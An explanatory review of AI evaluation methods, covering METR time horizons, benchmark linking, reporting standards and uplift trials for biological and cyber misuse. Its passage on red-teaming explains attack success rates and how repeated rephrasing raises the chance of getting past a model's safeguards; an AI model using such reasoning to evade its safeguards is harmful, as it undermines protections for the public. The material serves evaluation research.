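Minutes are easy to understand, but equal steps in time may not be equal steps in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. When they estimated abilities without converting them to time, the rescaled results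 almost matched METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a good scale of ability even where its values in minutes are wrong.

The human times are uncertain too. About four people typically attempt each task, METR averages only the successful attempts, and for 29 percent of the tasks it relies on an expert's figure. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the variation between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis. If every human time were twice as long, every horizon would double and the ratios between models would stay the same, so the doubling time would not change. The trend could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler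 did not have the data to check.

The scale is weakest for long tasks. In January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. By March the suite was nearly saturated, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

METR then added longer and more open-ended tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that capabilities relevant to AI research and development were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Longer tasks are expensive to time because skilled people have to work through each one.

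Open-ended work is harder to put on this scale because success is a matter of judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A single time horizon based on checkable tasks would miss these weaknesses.

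The three scales make different compromises:

| Scale | What connects the tests | What a number means | Main assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Models that took several benchmarks | Position relative to other models and benchmarks | One number describes a model's capability |
| Demand-based scales | Ratings from shared rubrics | Level of a particular ability | The rubrics capture what makes tasks hard and mean the same everywhere |
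| METR time horizon | Human completion times | Length of task completed half the time | Human time predicts difficulty for AI |

The index is useful for tracking long-term trends across many benchmarks, and the demand-based profile can help someone choose a model for an unfamiliar task. The time horizon is the easiest to explain, but it covers the narrowest range of work.

### Converting one scale into another

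The researchers behind *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also found a formula for converting their capability scores (C) into METR horizons:

- horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

Converting capability scores to time horizons gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5. The scores explained 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, so the conversion works fairly well for METR's tasks.

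It may not work for other tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons inferred from Epoch AI's index with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that influential forecasts greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. The gap is a good reason not to apply benchmark horizons to work inside a company. But the companies' tasks were different from METR's and messier, so the gap does not show that METR measured its own tasks badly.

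Even scores from two versions of the same test may not be comparable. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a revision that enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. The horizon of one GPT-4 version fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. The ratio between the two horizons therefore rose from 16 to 59, though neither model had changed. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. Both GPT-4 figures also lie in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly changes with task length, so a small change in success rates could shift the horizon a lot.

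Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public evidence behind AI forecasts up to August 12, 2026, and compared the horizons of seven systems measured on both the old and new versions of the test. On a logarithmic scale, the slope relating new horizons to old ones was 1.206 (95 percent interval, 1.021 to 1.390). A slope of 1 would mean that every horizon changed by the same factor. At 1.206, a model whose horizon was twice another's on the old version would have one 2.3 times as long as the other's on the new version. Joining old and new results without adjustment would therefore distort the trend.

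Costa also compared MMLU with its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, using six systems scored on both. With scores converted to log-odds, the scale on which the item response formula is a straight line, Costa found a slope of 0.976, which suggests that the tests differ mainly in difficulty. With raw percentages the slope was 1.312, so the conclusion depends on which scale the analyst chooses.

Six or seven shared systems are too few to establish whether the true slope is 1. These comparisons had an 80 percent chance (their statistical power) of detecting a true slope that differed from 1 by about 25 percent. Detecting a 10 percent difference with the same power would take 23 to 31 shared systems, given the same noise and spread of scores. The slope of 0.976 is therefore weak evidence that MMLU and MMLU-Pro can be linked by a simple shift. Costa recommends choosing the shared systems in advance to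 cover the whole range of old scores, which could reduce the number needed.

The evidence for forecasts is also thin in other ways. Of the 62 systems in the audit, only seven had both a METR horizon and an estimate of the computing power used to train them. No open-weight model had a METR horizon. METR's programme supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results, so an error in its tasks could affect most of them. Costa selected the systems for this analysis, so the proportions may not hold for AI models in general.

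### Why linking needs results for each item

Evaluators can link tests using average scores, as Epoch AI does, but averaging loses information about individual items. Suppose half of a test's items have difficulty b = −2 and half have b = 2. A model with ability θ = 0 should score 50 percent, as it would if every item had b = 0. A model with θ = 1 should score 61 percent on the mixed test and 73 percent on the uniform one. An evaluator with only the averages can adjust the slope of the whole benchmark, but can't tell which items caused the difference.

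Using averages also makes the result depend on how questions are divided among benchmarks. *Rosetta Stone* points out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would almost double its weight in the calculation. The paper uses averages because many benchmarks don't publish results for individual questions.

Shared items are especially useful because models that took one test may no longer be available to take another. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models for the new suite, partly because some were no longer available. An evaluator can compare a retired model with a new one using items that both answered, but only if someone kept the retired model's answers.

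Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* that evaluators should normally publish the items, test conditions, responses and scores together. They built OpenEval, which collects more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items, with 11 to 252 models per dataset. Small samples remain a problem. Costa cites simulations in which item response methods gave unstable results when the models were few or closely related.

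The data can show which items make poor links. For each item, Jiang and colleagues calculated the correlation between models' scores on it and their scores on the rest of the test. One MMLU item had a correlation of 0.84, so stronger models were much more likely to get it right. Others had correlations near or below zero, which can mean the question is ambiguous or the answer key is wrong. MMLU-Pro had a smaller share of weak items, as its designers intended, but still had some.

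Jiang and colleagues also found a problem with a whole test, the part of bAbI meant to test simple deduction. For example, if wolves are afraid of mice and Emily is a wolf, what is Emily afraid of? The researchers grouped the items by which models tended to get them right. In one group the answer to all 240 items was "sheep", and in another it was "wolf" for 326 of 329. Models' scores therefore depended partly on which animals they tended to name. Linking this test to another test of deduction would carry that tendency into the common scale.

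### The risk of leaks

The main objection to publishing test questions and answers is that they may end up in training data. Jiang and colleagues reply that developers can filter out test items more easily when they know what the items are, and that outsiders can use the responses to investigate suspected leaks. They also accept safeguards such as keeping some items secret, limiting access to verified researchers, or delaying publication for a fixed period.

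Filtering depends on developers' cooperation, and a simple text filter can miss a paraphrase or translation. Publishing responses may add to the risk, because a strong model's correct answer can include a worked solution. Delaying publication works for a benchmark that evaluators are about to retire, but not for questions that will link future tests, because those have to stay secret as long as evaluators use them.

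The calculations for linking scores don't require the text of the questions, however. Evaluators could keep the questions private and publish a stable identifier for each one, along with each model's score on it and the settings used. Item numbers alone would be unreliable identifiers, since Batzner and colleagues found different questions under the same numbers. A digital fingerprint calculated from the exact text would show whether two evaluators used the same question, without revealing the question itself. Outsiders could then fit an item response model and find questions with suspicious results, but they would need the text to find out what was wrong with them.

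## Reporting results in a common form

Whether researchers can rerun a test or link it to another depends on what the evaluator published about it. In *Evaluation Cards*, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this information is missing across 101,955 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

### What published results leave out

The team judged whether an outsider could rerun a test by looking for two settings, the temperature and the maximum length of the model's reply. For agent tests, they also looked for the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. Of 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric, 96.5 percent lacked at least one required item. The reply limit was missing from 95.6 percent and the temperature from 93.9 percent. None of the agent results included the evaluation plan or the run limits.

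An ordinary benchmark result can pass this check without naming its harness, so both of the conflicting MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B could have passed, even though the harness caused the conflict. The EvalEval Coalition, the research community behind the project, now asks on its website that developers report more details, including the harness version, the reasoning budget and the number of attempts.

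Developers' own results had the least documentation. Both the developer and an outside evaluator had reported results for 180 model-benchmark pairs. The outside evaluators' records contained 16.6 percent of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none.

Ghosh and colleagues also scored each benchmark's documentation on 28 fields, such as its goals, scoring rules and known limitations. The median score was 10.7 percent, or three of the 28 fields. This figure reflects the collection's coverage as much as the benchmarks' own documentation. The descriptions come from Auto-BenchmarkCards, a tool that uses a language model to write them from papers and online repositories, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, the documentation score was 93 percent for those with a description and 11 percent for the others. The median benchmark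 is therefore probably one that the tool had not covered, and its creators may have documented it well elsewhere.

### When two organisations report the same test

Of 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, 98.2 percent had results from only one party, usually not the developer. Developers alone supplied 15.1 percent of results on agent benchmarks, 12.5 percent on general benchmarks and 0.8 percent on safety benchmarks. The safety figure may understate developers' own testing, because they keep many of their safety tests private and those results may never have reached the collection.

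When more than one party did report, Ghosh and colleagues checked whether the scores differed by more than 5 percent of the metric's range, which is five points on a scale from 0 to 100. They give two very different answers:

| What they counted | Number | Share with a large difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs of a model and a benchmark with results from several parties | about 900 | 7.2% |
| Groups of scores from several organisations for the same model, benchmark and metric | 181 | 51.9% |

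The two percentages differ because they have different denominators. Two organisations may test the same model on the same benchmark but report different metrics, so their scores cannot be compared. Such a pair still counts towards the 900 and lowers the percentage. Only 181 groups have comparable scores, so at least four-fifths of the pairs could not have shown a difference. The 51.9 percent is the better measure of how often comparable scores disagree, but it is based on 181 cases that were not chosen at random.

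The 5 percent threshold also doesn't account for chance. On a 15-problem AIME exam, each problem is worth 6.7 percentage points, so two runs that differ by a single answer would count as a disagreement. On MMLU, which has about 16,000 questions, scores of 80 and 84 percent would not count as a disagreement, although chance would almost never produce that gap.

Some disagreements may come from the software that matches names across sources. In a check of 200 names of each kind, it matched 98.3 percent of models correctly, but only 86.7 percent of metrics and 77.4 percent of benchmarks. In one of the paper's examples, Hugging Face reported a score of 20.9 percent for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, while another evaluator, Arcadia Impact, reported 61.8 percent. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different models. Large differences on MMLU-Pro were rare, and the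 audit flagged only six of the 166 models that had results from at least two organisations.

### One record, block by block

The results in the audit come from Every Eval Ever, the shared repository that Batzner and colleagues maintain. About 150 researchers gave feedback on its format. Each record describes one evaluation run in five blocks:

- **Source.** This block names the organisation behind the result and its relationship to the developer. It also shows whether the contributor ran the test or copied the score from a paper or leaderboard.
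- **Model and access.** The record identifies the model and either the company that hosted it or the software that ran it locally.
- **Settings.** These include the temperature, the reply limit and the prompt template. If a setting is unknown, the contributor leaves it out instead of entering a default.
- **Results.** Each score comes with its scale and direction, because 0.31 is a good result if it measures toxicity and a poor one if it measures working code.
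- **Item-level data.** An optional second file holds the prompts, replies and scores, and an agent's tool calls. It identifies each item by a fingerprint calculated from the question and the reference answer.

Here is an abbreviated record for GPT-4o, which Ghosh and colleagues reproduce:

| Block | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Source | Stanford's CRFM, a third party; copied from published results |
| Harness | HELM, version unknown |
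| Model and access | GPT-4o, version of November 20, 2024; host unknown |
| Settings | None |
| Results | MMLU-Pro: 0.713 on a scale from 0 to 1, higher is better; five other scores |
| Item-level data | None |

This record is valid because the format requires very little. Batzner and colleagues accepted partial records so that they could include older results. A reader can see who tested which model but can't rerun the test.

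The missing settings may well exist. HELM saves the temperature and reply limit in its run files, but whoever made this record took the scores from the leaderboard's summary. An empty field therefore shows only that the information didn't reach the repository, and the evaluator may still have published it. The same caution applies to the 96.5 percent in the audit and to the complete absence of settings in developers' results.

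Few evaluators would retype their results in a new format, so the project provides converters that translate the output of HELM, EleutherAI's harness and Inspect. The HELM converter combines up to five files, which store settings, replies and scores separately. Volunteers have written other converters for public leaderboards, which usually contain less detail. Conversion can introduce errors. If EleutherAI's logs have no numeric score for an item, the converter enters a zero and marks the answer as wrong. A researcher would have to check the original scores, which the converter stores in the same record, to tell a missing score from a real failure.

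Batzner and colleagues calculated how often each field had an entry in each of the 31 formats they found, and averaged the results:

| Field | Average share filled in |
| --- | --- |
| Model name | 100% |
| Link to the source | 96% |
| Metric identifier | 77% |
| Number of samples behind the uncertainty estimate | 30% |
| Hosting company | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Maximum reply length | 23% |
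| Number of parameters in the model | 3% |
| Model licence | 3% |

These averages give every format equal weight, so a small project with careful records counts as much as a huge one. If every result is weighted equally instead, the hosting company is missing or unknown for more than 98 percent of them. Much of the difference probably comes from alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers, which supplied 71 percent of the results. Papers rarely present settings in a form software can read.

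The repository's coverage is also lopsided. Excluding human baselines, five companies made 23 of the 24 systems with the most results. The collection in *Evaluation Cards* is less than half as large and also overrepresents leading models and English-language benchmarks. Neither set of percentages is a reliable estimate for AI evaluation as a whole.

When two records conflict, Batzner and colleagues keep both. They don't decide which LLaMA 65B score is right, but a reader can see that the harnesses differed. Nobody can edit a record once the repository has accepted it. A correction goes in a new record, and the old one stays, with a link to its replacement, so that earlier analyses remain reproducible.

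### From benchmark family to metric

Evaluation Cards, the website that Ghosh and colleagues built on this repository, adds descriptions of the benchmarks and gives every score an address with up to five levels. For one of GPT-5's mathematics scores, they are:

1. Family: MATH, a group of related benchmarks
2. Composite: Artificial Analysis, which combines several benchmarks
3. Benchmark: MATH-500
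4. Split: advanced mathematics
5. Metric: accuracy

A reader who sees only a GPT-5 score "on MATH" can't tell which of these it refers to. Three organisations report MATH-500 scores for GPT-5 that range from 84.7 to 98.9 percent, and a reader needs the full address to start finding out why. The addresses also prevent double counting. For example, the GPT-4o record contains six scores, one of which is the mean of the others. The software labels the mean as a summary and leaves it out of rankings.

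The website then calculates four signals:

| Signal | Question | Calculation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reproducibility | Could someone rerun the test? | Flags a result if any required setting is missing |
| Completeness | Is there enough documentation to interpret the score? | Average over 28 fields, each scored from 0 to 1 |
| Provenance | Who reported the score? | Shows whether the source is the developer, an outsider or both, and lists risks linked to the benchmark |
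| Comparability | Do the reported scores agree? | Flags a result if (highest − lowest) / range of the metric > 0.05 |

The comparability signal covers scores from different parties and scores from one party using different setups. Ghosh and colleagues give no overall grade because they want to show readers what is missing without enforcing a standard.

Ghosh and colleagues chose the fields through a literature review. They started with 748 sources, kept 52 papers from 2020 to 2025, and extracted 730 recommendations, which they sorted into five stages: design, preparation, running the test, later upkeep, and publication. Reporting and transparency came up in 44 percent of the recommendations, monitoring after release in 5 percent, and the tools for running tests in 2 percent. They conclude that the literature treats poor evaluation more as a failure to disclose than as a failure of practice.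 Searching for standards, guidelines and frameworks may have contributed to this result, since these tend to be about documentation.

The team also interviewed 12 people who run evaluations or use them in policy work. Nearly all the technical evaluators raised reproducibility, and everyone in policy wanted to know who had reported a score. Policy staff had little time to piece together technical details. The website therefore has a research view, which lists the missing settings, and a summary view, with a sentence explaining that nobody documented how the model was prompted. The interviewees liked the website, but the team had found them through its own contacts, and most worked in North America.

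### Model reports, factsheets and advance plans

Someone who wants to know whether a model could help to make a biological weapon needs the developer's conclusion and the reasons for it, as well as a database of scores. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) offers a checklist of 28 criteria for how developers should report benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities when they publish reports with new models. Under these criteria, developers should explain which threat a test is relevant to, how they elicited and graded the answers, how uncertain the scores are and how well human experts do. They should also state what result would have changed their conclusion.

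In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the checklist, which they had helped write, to three reports from spring 2025. The reports predate the checklist, so the results show what developers reported without it. For its best-documented test, OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met 5 of 19.

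The developers could have learned from one another. On a virology test that all three used, only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals, but it left out the human expert scores that the other two gave. Of the 23 criteria that Reed and colleagues counted, 16 were each partly met by at least one report. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question and fully describing the elicitation.

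The virology test also shows how an omission can mislead. OpenAI had its models choose a single correct answer, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 percent. SecureBio, which created the test, later published a recommended version in which the model has to find all the correct answers. On that version, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. A reader of OpenAI's report could have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology, when the easier format may have been unable to show the improvement. OpenAI disclosed the format but did not explain how it might affect the result.

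*Eval Factsheets* (2025) proposes a questionnaire for people who create evaluations. It covers an evaluation's context, scope, structure, method and alignment, and the paper applies it to ImageNet (image recognition), HumanEval (programming) and MT-Bench (conversation, graded by a model). A factsheet describes the evaluation method, so readers would still need a separate record of the settings behind each score.

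Evaluators fill in all these forms after they know the results. Someone who tried 20 prompts could accurately document the best one and not mention the other 19. Preregistration is meant to prevent this by having researchers publish a time-stamped plan before they collect or analyse the data, and later report any departures from it. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, was preregistered. Its plan specified which papers to include, how to handle missing values and which analyses to run, and the published paper lists the deviations.

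Preregistration is harder to verify for AI tests than for clinical trials, which take months and involve many people. An evaluator can run a benchmark privately in a few minutes, look at the scores and then register a plan, so a time stamp shows only that the plan existed before publication, not that it existed before the test.

| Proposal | Who fills it in | When | What it adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
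| Every Eval Ever | Evaluators and volunteers, mostly with converters | After a run | Settings and scores that software can compare |
| STREAM | Model developers | When they release a model | The reasoning from a test to a claim about risk |
| *Eval Factsheets* | Creators of evaluations | When they document a method | A description of how the evaluation works |
| Preregistration | Whoever runs the study | Before the results | A way to spot choices made after seeing the data |

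These proposals overlap less than their names suggest, and a careful evaluator could use all four. Filling out every form would be a lot of work for a small team, which is a good reason to have software copy the shared details from one form to another.

### What evaluators should share and withhold

Canada's AI safety institute gives more general advice in the AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, part of a series by members of the International Network. It asks evaluators to share at least the purpose of the test, the method, the exact system and settings, the uncertainty and limitations, and any conflicts of interest. It also says that almost every evaluation should include a confidence interval. Seemingly minor details can matter too. If a test asks who the prime minister of Canada is, readers need to know the date of the answer key.

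The institute is open by default, but it lists three things to withhold: dangerous content, such as questions and answers about making weapons; methods for getting around a model's safeguards; and some test questions, to keep them out of training data. It recommends disclosing different amounts to different audiences. The public might get a description of the dataset and a few invented examples, while governments and other trusted bodies might get more of the sensitive material, and the developer might get the details it needs to fix a weakness.

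STREAM similarly lets a developer omit sensitive details if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government safety institute, and publishes a statement from that body. Readers then have to trust that body instead of checking the details themselves, but this is better than relying on the developer alone.

However, security concerns can't explain most of the gaps in the audit, since disclosing the temperature and reply limit used for a mathematics test would not help anyone build a weapon. Commercial secrecy is a more plausible reason for withholding a system prompt or a scaffold that took months to develop. But a developer that advertises a score achieved with a secret scaffold could at least disclose that it used its own scaffold and whether customers can use it.

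### Whether better forms would help

A fully documented test can still be a bad one. A developer could complete every field for BBQ, the bias benchmark whose scores follow reasoning ability, without making the score a better measure of bias. McCaslin and colleagues stress that their checklist covers the quality of the reporting, not of the test. Ghosh and colleagues worry about "safetywashing", in which developers present a high completeness score as evidence of a good evaluation. Leaving out an overall grade makes this less tempting, but a company could still advertise that it had filled in 26 of 28 fields.

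Documentation makes bad tests easier to catch. SecureBio's results were informative about o3 partly because OpenAI had stated which answer format it used. Without that detail, outsiders would have had two conflicting sets of scores and no obvious explanation.

A more practical problem is that people don't fill in voluntary forms. Evaluation Cards has fields for a preregistration link and for whether a benchmark is still in use, and both were empty for all 635 benchmarks. The project was new, so this may improve. But in both collections, the fields filled in most often are the ones needed to publish any score, such as the model's name and the score itself.

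Converters could fill many of the gaps with little work by supplying settings that a harness has already saved, but they can't recover why evaluators chose a test, how many prompts they tried first or what result would have changed their conclusion. Someone has to write those down, and a developer has little reason to do so if the answers would weaken its claims. Conferences, leaderboards, large customers and regulators could require this information before accepting a result.

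## Measuring risks and effects on people

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. METR (2026) notes that it was still unclear whether AI could help a novice do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do. A fuller report of o3's score would not have settled this, because the test measured only the model's answers. The risk also depends on who asks, whether the system refuses, and what the person can do with the reply.

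### From capability to harm

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023) divides safety evaluation into three layers: what the AI system can do, what happens when people use it, and how it affects institutions and society. In the paper's example of misinformation, a capability test can show how often a chatbot gets facts wrong. Whether it misleads anyone depends on who uses it, for what purpose, and whether the application clearly labels generated content. Any loss of public trust in the media depends on social norms and on institutions such as fact-checkers.

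The idea comes from safety engineering. Engineers used to test each component of a plant separately and add up the results, but this works badly when software and people interact in many ways.

Safeguards and the user's own skill are especially important in deliberate misuse, so it helps to divide the chain more finely:

| Link | Question | Evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | Can the model produce the dangerous or false output at all? | Benchmarks and agent tasks |
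| Safeguards | Does the released system produce it when someone tries to get it? | Adversarial testing |
| Help to the user | Do people achieve more with the system than without it? | Uplift studies |
| Ordinary use | What goes wrong when people use the system as intended? | Field testing |
| Wider effects | What changes in a profession, a market or an election? | Surveys, incident records and comparisons between places |

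Ranking models by a capability test alone can make the less dangerous one look more dangerous. Suppose model A answers 90 percent of a set of dangerous questions correctly with its safeguards off, but the safeguards block 99 percent of such requests when on. Model B answers 60 percent correctly and has no safeguards. If A's safeguards block easy and hard questions equally often, someone who asks a dangerous question gets a correct answer 0.9 percent of the time from A and 60 percent of the time from B.

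The ranking could change again with a persistent user. If each rephrased request to A had an independent 1 percent chance of getting past the safeguards, a user who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A real attacker might learn from failures and succeed more often, or the company might close the account after ten tries. A correct answer adds little risk if the user could have found it in a library or can't carry out the instructions.

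Capability tests are still a sensible place to start because they cost less than trials with people. If a model can't produce the dangerous output even after thorough elicitation, there is less reason to run such a trial. If it can, the evaluator needs evidence about the other links between that output and harm.

### What an attack success rate means

Red teams and other adversarial testers often report an attack success rate, the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. When testers choose their own attacks, the rate depends on the testers as well as the system. It rises when testers are more skilled or repeat an attack that has already worked. The rate is weak evidence about everyday use, as the ChatSearch example showed.

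The measured success rate also depends on whether testers count attempts or goals. Suppose they have 50 forbidden goals, such as getting instructions for a particular crime, and try ten prompts for each. If 25 of the 500 attempts succeed, the success rate per attempt is 5 percent. Those successes could be spread over 25 goals (50 percent of the goals) or confined to three (6 percent). In the first case, a developer who counts attempts and a critic who counts goals could report rates of 5 percent and 50 percent for the same test.

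Other differences between tests are harder to see from the numbers:

- One evaluator may count any reply that starts to comply as a success, while another counts only instructions that would work.
- Some testers have only a chat window. Others can change the system prompt or retrain the model.
- A tester may have ten minutes or three weeks.
- The target may be the model alone or a product with filters and account monitoring.

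Using the same list of attacks on two systems removes some of these differences. But if testers developed the list against one system, the attacks that worked on it may fail on the other, making the other look safer than it is. A developer may also have trained its model to refuse those particular prompts.

A fairer comparison would give the same testers a fixed time with each system, such as eight hours, in random order, and let them adapt their attacks. The result could be the time to the first success. Testers who never succeed would count as "more than eight hours", because dropping them would make the system look easier to break. Weidinger and colleagues point out that adversarial testing can measure how much friction a malicious user meets, as well as what the system can do.

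Finding no successful attack is also weak evidence without a count of the attempts. If 300 independent attempts drawn at random from some population all fail, the success rate in that population is probably below 1 percent, because the 95 percent upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. This limit does not apply to kinds of attack that nobody tried.

A common vocabulary would at least let readers see when two tests assumed different attackers. On November 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, particularly agents. It classifies attacks by when in the system's life they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Two evaluators who used these categories could still define success differently, but readers would know whether both had tested against, say, an outsider with no access to the model's weights.

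### Uplift studies

An uplift study tests whether an attacker gains anything from using an AI system, which a successful attack alone doesn't show. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the system, which balances skill, motivation and other differences between the groups on average. If the groups' results then differ by more than chance would usually produce, the AI is the likely cause.

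"Uplift" is an awkward name for a measured effect because it implies that AI helps. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label for this reason, and because it doesn't specify the study design, the target quantity or the direction of the effect. Researchers can express the effect as a difference or a ratio, which can give very different impressions. If success rises from 1 to 4 percent in one study and from 20 to 80 percent in another, the ratio is fourfold in both, but AI adds three successes per 100 people in the first and 60 in the second.

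The comparison group determines what question the study answers. In a risk assessment, the comparison group without AI usually has internet access, because an attacker would have it too. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) instead describes a comparison with an existing model. Before releasing Beam, Reflection gave ten novices access to it and ten others access to Kimi K3, and had them plan how to reconstruct a virus. This design suits a developer that wants to know whether its release would add to the danger from models people can already use.

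With 20 participants and one large outlier, the difference was not statistically significant. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. Comparing the two groups can't establish this, because both had AI. To support that conclusion, Reflection would need a group without AI or an agreed standard for how good a plan must be before it is dangerous.

Researchers also have to choose which outcome to measure, because writing a plan, answering questions and growing cells in a laboratory are different abilities. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends measuring five things separately: finding information, planning experiments, troubleshooting, carrying out the physical work and recovering from failure. It also recommends reporting results for each group of users. A state laboratory starts with far more skill than a lone novice, so its relative gain from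 AI may be smaller, but even a small gain there could be more dangerous.

RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* applies the second recommendation's approach to cyberattacks. In its trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026, half of the 157 participants received AI tools for tasks such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The participants came from different skill tiers, and a single average across all tiers could hide a large effect on one.

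### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI help in a biology laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, attempted tasks that model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. They blocked AI tools for the second group, and the people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

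The AI models ran with their safety classifiers turned off, so the trial measured how much they helped users without one of the usual safeguards. All participants had four hours of training in using AI before random assignment. The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless laboratory virus.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed all three. The AI group's rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. The lack of a significant difference therefore doesn't show that AI is no help.

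The trial was too small for how hard the tasks turned out to be. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, but the internet group's rate was only 6.6 percent. At that rate, a trial of this size had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate to roughly 12 percent. It had a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would raise the rate to about 17 percent.

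Cell culture was much easier, with success rates of 69 percent for the AI group and 55 percent for the internet group (P = 0.059). Among those who attended nearly all the sessions, the rates were 80 and 63 percent (P = 0.025). The lower P value is less convincing than it looks because the researchers tested four individual tasks. If AI had no effect and the tests were independent, at least one of the four would still give a P value of 0.025 or less about 10 percent of the time.

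After seeing the results, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86 percent probability that the true ratio is above 1. They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the AI group for 21 of them. Most plausibly, AI helps modestly, and a very large effect is unlikely, at least for these models and novices.

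### Why the help was limited

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing or watching. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. But Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the DNA assembly task in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found another explanation. Participants had to choose pieces of DNA from a supplied collection before joining them in the laboratory.

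In the original analysis, 56 members of the AI group counted as having requested the right pieces, and only 12 went on to finish the task. That suggested a 21 percent success rate at the bench and a serious lack of hands-on skill. The laboratory notebooks showed something else. Many people had requested the right pieces along with wrong ones and then used the wrong ones:

| Stage | People in the AI group |
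| --- | --- |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Finished the task | 12 |

Only 29 people could have succeeded at the bench, so the success rate there may have been as high as 41 percent. Those 29 may also have been more careful than the rest, who would then have done worse even with the right pieces. Still, choosing the pieces takes no manual skill, and the models often gave bad advice about it. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial could find more uplift.

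The trial's result is therefore already out of date as an estimate of current risk. The AI changed even during the trial, as participants gained access to GPT-5 on August 7 and to Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, four days before the end. Researchers can rerun a benchmark on a new model in an afternoon, but repeating a laboratory trial takes new participants and months of work.

### Comparing uplift results

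A trial done entirely on computers found a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 57 novices answered biology questions or completed coding and agentic tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, according to a comparison of studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). Some participants had experience prompting or evaluating AI models, which may have increased the effect.

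Neither 4.16 nor 1.42 should be treated as the correct uplift for novices and used to judge the other, because an AI model can answer a written question directly, but someone in a laboratory has to act on the answer. The same comparison lists a controlled trial with ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4, but it gives only descriptive statistics for that trial. Without uncertainty intervals, a reader can't tell whether the two ratios really differ.

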